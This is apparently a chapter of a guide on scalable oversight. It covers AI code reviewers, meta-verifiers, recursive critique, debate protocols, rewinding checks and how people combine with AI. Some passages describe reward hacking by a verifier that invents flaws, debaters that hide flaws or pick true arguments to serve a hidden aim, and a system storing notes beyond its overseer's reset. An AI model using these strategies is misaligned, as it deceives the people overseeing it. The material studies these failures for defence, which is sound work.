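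In a survey of developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time. Many used several agents or passes, but some said these sometimes caught the same issues.

Even within software, a reviewer's ability can vary widely. Many projects now include instruction files that tell AI agents how to work on the code. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of these files and found that the better AI reviewers caught only about 3 to 4% of the problems people had raised. Some AI reviewers approved of what people had flagged as a problem. For example, one file referred to a folder that didn't exist, and the AI reviewer listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths.

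### Choosing between missed flaws and false alarms

A critic that comments more will usually catch more flaws and raise more false alarms. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) measured this on a benchmark with a list of known issues. Its own tool had a precision of 25 to 38% and a recall of 12 to 20%, depending on the underlying model. Two versions of Claude Code caught more, with a recall of 23 to 29%, but only 7 to 8% of their comments matched a known issue. These precision figures are far lower than those in *CodeReviewBench*, partly because a valid comment counts as wrong if its issue isn't on the list. Zhang and colleagues found 41 concerns that at least three tools raised but their expert list left out. Precision figures are therefore comparable only when researchers define a valid comment in the same way.

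Trębacz and colleagues express the choice as a formula. A comment is worth showing if

P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm) > 0

where P is the chance that the comment is correct. Rearranging gives the lowest acceptable P:

P > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes through distraction and lost trust. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worth showing when P, the probability that it is correct, is above 15/70, or 21%. If the bug would take only 10 minutes to fix, P has to be above 75%. A critic should therefore report a suspected security hole on fairly weak evidence and leave out most doubtful points of style.

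OpenAI gave up some recall in its code reviewer for better precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The company wants the opposite from the automated checks it uses while training models to write code, where nobody has to read the false alarms. Companies that sell code reviewers probably tune them to stay silent when unsure, but a designer who uses one to oversee high-stakes work may want to hear about weak suspicions. Users can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report more or fewer findings.

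Code written by AI may need a more sensitive setting. Developers changed the code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests, and after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. When OpenAI reduced the reviewer's computing budget, the reviewer's recall of known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex changes, so shared blind spots could explain this, but Codex's bugs may also be harder to find. The test included only bugs that people had confirmed, so a designer can learn little from it about bugs that people can't see.

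### Checking the critic with another critic

A second critic can filter out false alarms before they reach the judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built one for mathematical proofs. They first trained a model to list the problems in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it when the score matched an expert's. The model could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the problems it listed. So they also trained a "meta-verifier", which reads the list and judges whether the problems are real and justify the score.

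Training the first model with this extra feedback raised the average quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so the model may partly have learned to write critiques that this meta-verifier rates highly. Shao and colleagues also found that models need fewer examples to learn to check reported problems than to find them. In the last rounds of training, this pair of AI checks replaced human labelling, and spot checks showed that the AI labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

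A filter like this can't catch flaws that the first critic missed. Take the 240 flags from the earlier example, and suppose a second critic dismisses 75% of the false alarms but also 5% of the deserved flags. It removes 60 false alarms and 8 deserved flags. The judge has far fewer false alarms to review, and their share of the flags falls from 33% to 12%, but errors among accepted outputs rise from 5.3% to 5.8%. To catch the 40 wrong outputs that the first critic missed, someone has to look again at the outputs that received no flags.

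For that, Shao and colleagues run the first critic many times on each proof. They accept the proof if no run turns up a problem that the meta-verifier confirms, and reject it if enough runs do. As with any repeated check, the extra runs help only with flaws that the critic misses by chance.

### The recursive hypothesis

If judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging a critique of a critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this pattern continues with each further level of critique.

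Their protocol starts with two independent answers to a multiple-choice question, each with its reasoning:

1. A critic reads the question and both answers, explains what is right or wrong with them and gives its own answer.
2. A second-level critic reads all of this, including two first-level critiques, and gives its own answer.
3. A third-level critic reads everything so far, including two second-level critiques, and does the same.

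A critic at any level can reject both views it receives, unlike the judge of a typical debate, who has to pick a side.

Higher levels of critique take more work, so the researchers compared them with simple votes that took about the same effort. A second-level critique requires five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final critique. With the same effort, three people could each critique the same two answers and then vote. The experiments used 32 Chinese graduates and 64 questions per task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

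| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao maths (university entrance exam) | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Gaokao Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every step on all five tasks, reaching 93.8% in maths and 67.2% in English at the third level, which only those two tasks had. People generally became more confident without taking longer.

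The last column makes the result look less impressive. A critique of critiques beat a vote of three ordinary critiques by four points in maths and by less than three on the other tasks, except Chinese reading, where they tied. With 64 questions, one question is worth 1.6 points. Most of the improvement over a single critique could therefore have come from having more people look at the question. The experiment also doesn't directly measure whether people can tell good critiques from bad ones, because it scores only the final answer, which people at every level could work out for themselves.

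### People judging AI, and AI judging itself

The researchers then had AI models write everything except the last step. They chose harder questions, on which the models did better than the participants. The first column below shows how many of the 64 questions the participants got right alone, and the others show their results after reading the AI's work up to each level.

| Task and model | Alone | AI answers | AI critiques | AI critiques of critiques |
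|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-72B | 28 | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 22 | 43 | 41 | 46 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 38 | 43 | 41 |

In maths with the larger model, human accuracy rose from 44% to 69% and then 70%, before falling to 66%. Much of the initial 25-point rise came from seeing the AI's answers, which were right 63% of the time. People who criticised those answers were about 5 points more accurate than the AI. That is a real contribution from judges who could solve fewer than half the problems alone, but it is much smaller than the initial rise.

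The drop at the third level is three questions. A score near 68% on 64 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points, or seven questions, so the drop could easily be chance, as could the five-question rise in English. Across the four rows, people got 100 of 256 questions right on their own, 159 after reading the answers, 165 after reading the critiques and 164 after reading the critiques of critiques. The first level clearly helped, but the later differences are too small, in an experiment of this size, to show whether the higher levels helped at all.

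Models did worse when they judged their own work at every level. In most cases, their critiques and higher-order critiques were hardly more accurate than their original answers. Qwen2.5-14B did improve a little on difficult questions. Its accuracy rose in mathematics from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique and 35.9% with three, and in science from 22.1% to 23.8% and then 24.3%.

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's critiques depended almost entirely on whether the two answers it judged were right. When both were right, it agreed with them 98.4% of the time. When one was right and the other wrong, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time, only slightly better than chance. When both were wrong, it found the right answer in 1.1% of cases, and in 1.3% at the third level, so extra levels did almost nothing to help it recover from a shared mistake.

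All these models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably write much better critiques. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with frontier models and problems that experts find hard. Recursive critique would be most useful in that setting, but its value there remains a hypothesis.

### When another level won't help

Recursive critique works when each level narrows the question. Suppose a critic objects that step 12 of a proof divides by x − 2, which might be zero. A second critic replies that the problem only allows values of x above 2. The judge can now settle the dispute by reading one line of the problem, without understanding the rest of the proof.

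A legal memo can produce a different chain of critiques. The first critic objects that a recent ruling invalidates the memo's main argument, and the second replies that the ruling doesn't cover this type of contract. A third disagrees about how courts have read the ruling. Each question is as hard as the last because they all depend on the same knowledge of contract law. If the AI lacks that knowledge, extra levels of critique don't produce better evidence.

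Critiquing a critique can require the same ability as the original critique. *ScalePRM* (2025), a method for training models to check mathematics, instructs the second-level critic to think about how it would verify each step itself, without referring to the first critic's work. This is a sensible way to avoid copying the first critic's mistakes, but a model that can't verify the steps doesn't gain that ability by being the second-level critic.

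This is a particular danger with an uneven system, which may write fluent critiques in a field where it checks work poorly. Flaws of omission are also hard to catch at every level of critique. When Claude Fable 5.2 made a joyless course for Mollick, no single line was wrong, so a critic had no error to quote. McAleese and colleagues mention a similar problem with bugs spread across many parts of a program.

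Giving the critic a tool is better than adding another level of critique. A reviewer that could list a project's folders would have found that one of them didn't exist. Using a different critic that has the missing ability is also better, even if that critic is weaker overall. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from weaker models can improve a stronger model's answers, although low-quality critiques reduce the benefit.

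Marro and colleagues suggest a third response, which lets critics object that an output is too obscure to check. The critic has to identify the gap, such as an undefined symbol or an important claim with no justification. The designer can then require the system that produced the output to fill the gap before anyone accepts its work. This may turn a claim that nobody could judge into one with a checkable witness.

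### Splitting the evaluation into parts

Recursive reward modelling divides an evaluation into several simpler tasks, whereas recursive critique examines one disputed point in increasing depth. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed the method, gives the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. The person uses their reports to rate the novel, and those ratings train the writing AI. The assistants learned their tasks from human ratings at the previous stage.

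Each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps evaluate. The paper leaves open whether mistakes grow from stage to stage. If a plot summariser hides inconsistencies, the novelist could learn to write inconsistent plots, and an assistant trained on those novels might inherit the problem.

The split also has to cover everything that matters, because a system in training can get worse in any respect that nobody evaluates. Suppose the assistants catch 90% of the flaws in their own areas, but 15% of flaws fall outside every area. Together they catch 76.5% of all flaws (0.85 × 90%). Improving every assistant to 99% would raise this only to about 84%, while covering the missing areas equally well would raise it to 90%. More parts also bring more false alarms. If six assistants each wrongly flag 5% of good outputs independently, 26% of good outputs are flagged at least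 once.

For a jagged system, a designer should hand over the parts where tests have shown that the AI checks reliably, and where a person can confirm what it finds. An AI-written research report might be split like this:

| Question | Who answers it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code reproduce the reported numbers? | A program | Running the code settles it |
| Do the cited sources support the claims? | An AI critic that quotes the relevant passages | A person can check a quotation quickly |
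| Are the calculations right? | An AI checker that redoes them | A different result shows where to look |
| Could a fault in the set-up explain the findings? | A person, with suggestions from an AI critic | GPT-6 Astra missed such a fault in its own experiment |
| Is the conclusion useful? | A person | The answer depends on what the user needs |
| Does this list leave anything out? | A person, after an AI critic suggests additions | Nobody checks what the list omits |

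The last row adapts a proposal from the 2018 paper, in which one agent divides up the evaluation and another looks for missing aspects. The person should make the final decision on that row, because a system that doesn't detect a weakness is unlikely to suggest checking for it.

### When to stop adding levels

McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they didn't know when a further step of recursive reward modelling would be appropriate, and later work hasn't settled the question. These rules are a reasonable starting point:

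1. Stop as soon as the judge can settle the dispute directly, for example by running a test or reading a quoted passage.
2. Before adding a level, spend the same effort on more first-level critiques and compare the results on outputs with known flaws. Keep the extra level only if it does better.
3. Use one level by default. Add a second if false alarms are overwhelming the judge, and a third only if it helps in the designer's own tests, because the published evidence for it is so thin.
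4. If two levels in a row fail to make the question narrower, change the critic, add a tool or ask for a more detailed output.
5. Set a limit in advance, and decide what happens to disputes that reach it. In high-stakes work, the system shouldn't use an output while a serious objection remains unresolved.
6. Spend part of the saved effort on a random sample of outputs that received no flags, since each error found there shows the designer a kind of flaw that the critics miss.

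## Setting up a debate that helps the judge

A critique gives the judge only objections to an answer. In a debate, the other side can reply, and the two compete for the judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. A basic debate works like this:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They may agree.
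2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the debate and picks the side that said the most useful true thing.
4. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In one of the paper's examples, a debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and its opponent recommends Bali. The first debater replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a fact the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

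In the original proposal, debates provide the reward during training, and the trained system can then answer questions without a debate. A designer can also use debates to decide whether to accept finished outputs, as most of the experiments below do.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows why this might be true. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six. The opponent asks for the count in each half, and the debater says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The second count is wrong, so the opponent asks the debater to split that range. The debater claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The second count is wrong again, and when asked to split it, the debater claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Finally, the debater has to say that 15 or 16 is prime. The judge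 only has to add small numbers and check this last claim, which is easy. Exposing a false count of the primes up to a billion would take about 30 splits.

This example illustrates a more general result. A judge who can only check certificates can settle problems in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters would let the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that an honest debater in the original framework could need an exponential number of steps. They design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent that can take exponentially many. However, the debater has to write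 out its whole argument in a form that people can judge.

The 2018 paper also included a small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels.

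### Matched opponents and a capable judge

Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters are about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. They address this by using the same model on both sides. But a model with uneven abilities can still be much weaker at attacking a proof than at defending it.

Model A from the earlier example catches only 40% of wrong solutions. If two copies of it debate its wrong solutions, and the judge never finds a flaw alone but accepts a sound objection 90% of the time, the debate exposes 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of them. If the opponent is instead model B, which catches 80%, the debate exposes 72%. A longer debate between copies of model A wouldn't help much, because model A won't object to a step it rates as correct.

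The judge has to be able to settle the last small claim the debaters reach. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, such as whether one statement about left adjoints follows from three others. A judge who knows basic logic might settle this without knowing what a left adjoint is. But the paper leaves open whether people are good at judging such steps, and whether a debater could slip in one that only looks logical. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

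An AI judge may be unable to settle the claim on which a debate ends, even if the debaters have done everything right. In a code review, for example, a dispute might depend on which version of a library the company's servers use. A judge can look this up in seconds if it has access to the servers, but otherwise it can only guess. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that a judge can settle the particular claims on which debates in a field end.

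Some disputes, like the earlier one about contract law, never become easier to settle. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the last statements still change the judge's mind, the debate isn't converging and the designer shouldn't rely on its verdict.

### When nobody can locate the flaw

A dishonest debater can also win by hiding a flaw so well that neither side can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can win by pointing to the range that contains 83, which is a factor of 8,051.

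Now suppose the number is the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. A quick test can show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Both debaters know that the claim about one of the ranges is false, but neither knows which one. The opponent has to guess, and the debater then splits the chosen range into ten more. If one range in ten is wrong each time, the opponent has a one in a million chance of following the flaw through six rounds, so the judge will almost certainly rule against the opponent, even though the opponent is right.

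Obfuscation also appeared naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. It could be a particular problem for uneven systems, which may be much better at detecting that something is wrong than at finding the flaw. For example, the critics that Saunders and colleagues studied had information about quality that was missing from their written critiques.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One side, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other side, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until it is small enough for the judge to settle. The last bet pays the prover

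payoff = direction × (outcome − estimate)

The direction is +1 for a bet that the estimate is too low and −1 for a bet that it is too high. The outcome is 1 if the judge finds the part true and 0 if not. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Bets in earlier rounds work similarly, and penalise the estimator if its estimate for a claim doesn't fit its estimates for that claim's parts.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance, since one part must be false. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for a random part, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. But if all ten parts are true and the estimator still gives each one 90%, an honest prover gains 0.1 every time. The prover therefore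 gains more on average by telling the truth than by hiding a flaw, even though nobody has found the flaw.

This only works if the estimator is well calibrated, at least as far as the prover can tell. The earlier system was right only 60% of the time in its weak field when it stated 90% confidence. A prover that knew this could bet that its estimates were too high and gain 0.3 on average, whether or not the main claim was true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists and needs computing power comparable to the prover's, but an ordinary language model may not be one. A designer would have to measure calibration on the parts of arguments, separately in each field. The proof's bound on the estimator's computing power also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is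 practical only when the prover splits claims into a few parts at a time.

The protocol can also reject correct arguments that are too fragile. In the paper, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority changes at most 20% of the time. In a proof with ten necessary steps, ρ is 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step can add up to a 50% chance that the proof fails.

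Prover-estimator debate therefore works better for conclusions based on a lot of overlapping evidence than for long proofs. For long proofs, the paper suggests using Lean. The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

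### When debate helped a weaker judge

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. Debaters who quote a hidden text give the judge new evidence, so the first result doesn't show that debate helps judges check work they can already see.

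Elasky and colleagues tested this. A proposer wrote an answer, and a critic using the same model said whether it agreed. Both then argued their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The comparison was consultancy, in which the proposer defended the same answer without a critic. The model never had to defend a position it disagreed with, so forced lying didn't weaken consultancy. The tasks were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so the researchers knew which answers were right.

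They scored the judges by macro-F1, which can't be raised by approving everything. The F1 score for one kind of verdict combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, because its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

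The table shows how much higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking, such as tracing the code or working out the puzzle's rule.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
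| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. The last two results are consistent with no effect, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

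Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two failures, they were about equally good. The successful judges also checked the critic's objections, while the others tended to only summarise them. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrote that the code handled 0 as a special case, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

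A successful debate was about a different program, which had to reject impossible requests for a tree with a certain total size. The critic explained that the program used the wrong minimum, and the judge confirmed this by working through a case that neither debater had tried.

The generation-verification gap did not predict where debate would help. In all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them. A designer therefore has to compare the critic with the judge, because a critic that checks answers better than it produces them may still have no information that the judge lacks.

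When debate worked, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so the critic's own mistakes limited how much debate could help. About 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle answers were wrong. The judge approved roughly 70% of these wrong answers after consultancy and 47% after debate. The critic had agreed with about half of the wrong answers.

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening agreed 94 to 99% of the time with judges who saw the whole debate. The full debate cost about two to four times as much. A single critique was therefore the better choice for these tasks, although rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters.

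A stronger judge also provided much of debate's benefit. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model raised the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score after debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 2 points and no longer statistically significant.

These findings come from only five pairings, all on tasks where a test or an answer key can settle who is right. The critic's advantage and the judge's willingness to check went together in all five, so the study can't show which matters more. Claude Opus rated how much checking the judges did, and no human has verified those ratings. But the largest differences, such as the fall from 82% to 31%, are unlikely to be due to chance.

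### Human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human judges with AI judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

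In debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, it changed from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may reflect that low start. Another group read the debates and then discussed them. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading, a gain in the same direction but not significant after correction for the number of tests. The discussion didn't improve accuracy further. Combining individual judgments in a vote weighted by confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

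The AI judges had mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

However, every AI judge in the table except Gemma was far more accurate than people after the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from the debates. This would fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge.

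To see whether debate could correct mistaken judges, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. The effect again varied by model, with debate raising the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowering that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. These judges might have been following the instruction instead of weighing the arguments, so their results are weaker evidence of how debate affects judges who are really mistaken.

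The study used short factual statements, which domain experts hadn't checked. Debates over long proofs or software could turn out differently for people and AI. But a designer can't assume that an AI judge will respond to a debate as a person would, or that two AI judges with similar accuracy will respond alike. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started within half a point of each other in accuracy and moved in opposite directions.

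### True arguments with another purpose

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a debate can be unsafe even when every statement in it is true and the judge reaches the right verdict. Several true arguments may be good enough to win, and a debater can choose the ones that also serve some other aim. For example, an AI system might correctly argue that a contract is valid, but choose evidence that makes one supplier look unreliable. The judge would then be right about the contract but have a slanted view of the supplier.

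In the paper's terms, the debater maximises a hidden objective while keeping its chance of winning above some threshold. The researchers model this mathematically with a debater that reports many probabilities and an opponent that can challenge any that are too far off. The debater can shade its reports slightly without losing, and so reveal information the judge never asked for. The amount revealed grows with the square of the shading and in proportion to the number of rounds. Halving the shading therefore cuts the amount revealed per round to a quarter, but a debate with four times as many rounds reveals the same total.

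The paper proposes looking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but requires more checking. In the model, rewarding correct verdicts doesn't rule out such behaviour, but this doesn't mean that current AI systems do it. A cautious designer can still reduce the opportunity for it by keeping debates short. People who need only the verdict could receive it with the evidence that settled the dispute, instead of the whole transcript.

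### Checking one system without an opponent

Debate's theoretical guarantees require one side to argue for the truth, which is a strong assumption if the designer doesn't trust any of the available models. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by letting the overseer return an AI system to a saved state. The overseer asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The system has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it.

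The method is for computations that depend on many small judgments and would give the same result if a few were wrong. A false result therefore means that more than some share of the judgments are wrong, so a random sample will probably include a wrong one. If that share is 5%, checking 60 judgments would catch a false result about 95% of the time. In a small experiment with a digit classifier, the overseer needed about 76 checks for computations with up to 67 million judgments. The method can't protect a long proof in which a single false step matters, since checking 60 of 10,000 steps would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. It also fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't reset.

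*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a method for a person reviewing one AI system's claim. The person makes a series of small checks, such as looking for a clash between two entries in a conference schedule, and rejects the claim if any check fails. The designer has to know how likely a false claim is to pass each check and how often people get a check wrong. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but also give people more chances to reject a true one by mistake. If a person does each check correctly 98% of the time, 30 checks would reject about 45% of true claims. The researchers tested the method only with AI models in the human role. The accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

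### An audit before using debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample and using debate only where it exists. The following audit builds on that advice, although nobody has tested the whole procedure. The designer should do it separately for each field:

1. Start with the labelled outputs from the earlier test of the system's checking, as long as the labels don't depend on the critic or the judge.
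2. Have the judge assess each output alone, and calculate its macro-F1.
3. Have the critic assess the same outputs, and compare its score with the judge's.
4. Show the judge the critic's opening, and then the full debate, and score its verdicts in both cases. Also test consultancy, to see whether the judge simply benefits from a longer explanation.
5. Read about 20 transcripts each of right outputs approved, right outputs rejected, wrong outputs approved and wrong outputs rejected. Count how often the judge did some checking of its own, with and without the critic.
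6. Choose the cheapest arrangement that clearly improves the judge's verdicts.

Small samples can mislead. With 120 puzzles, the estimated 14-point gain for the Gemini pairing had a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The labels also need checking. In an earlier experiment by the same team, debate seemed to raise a judge's rate of approving wrong code to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to errors in the benchmark's specifications and tests, which had marked some good code as wrong.

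The results of an audit might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Field | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with one critique | Judge with full debate | Judge checks claims | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 95% | One critique |
| Insurance claims | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 85% | Full debate |
| Tax questions | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 80% | Neither |
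| Spreadsheet models | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 25% | Neither, until the judge improves |

For Python code, one critique gives the judge almost all the benefit of a full debate. For insurance claims, the replies help the judge see which objections matter, so the full debate is worth running. Elasky and colleagues found no case where replies helped in this way, but one could occur where a dispute takes several steps to reach something the judge can settle. On tax questions, the critic has nothing to add, so the designer needs a better critic or another kind of checker. For spreadsheets, the critic has information the judge lacks, but the judge doesn't use it. The designer could give the judge a way to run the spreadsheet, replace the judge with a stronger model, or use the critic's verdict directly.

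Better instructions may also help. Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for objections that the judge can test, such as an input that makes a program fail. Critics should be free to agree, so that they don't have to invent flaws. When judges approved a wrong answer in the puzzles, it was nearly always because they had accepted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the answer followed it. The researchers therefore suggest asking the judge to name the check that would best distinguish the proposer's view from the critic's.

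A designer should rerun part of the audit after changing the judge's instructions, because the effects of a change are hard to predict. The original prompt told judges to be sceptical and verify answers independently, and one judge responded by inventing a bug in a correct program that both debaters had approved. Removing those instructions improved the Qwen3.5-35B judge's verdicts after consultancy but made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it more often failed to give a readable verdict.

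The audit isn't possible where nobody can say reliably which outputs are wrong, as with many research plans and business strategies. Debate might be especially useful there, because a critic could point out a hidden assumption the judge would have missed. Elasky and colleagues didn't test this. Until someone does, a designer can use debate to give an expert objections to investigate, and leave the verdict to the expert.

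## Dividing the checking between people and AI

A system with uneven abilities will check some cases better than people do and others worse, so a designer might hope for complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The designer can show the AI's advice to a person, who makes the decision, or send each case to whichever of the two is more likely to judge it correctly. Experiments suggest that both approaches are harder than they sound.

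### People using AI on their own work

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2023 experiment that gave "jagged" AI its name. The researchers assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it.

About half the consultants worked through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release, to develop a shoe for a neglected market. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Graders scored the results on a ten-point scale. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, and the two groups with AI averaged 5.7 and 5.9. The consultants with AI also completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster.

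The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes held details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to answer incorrectly without guidance.

| Group | Right recommendation | Coherence score (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
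| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60.0% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

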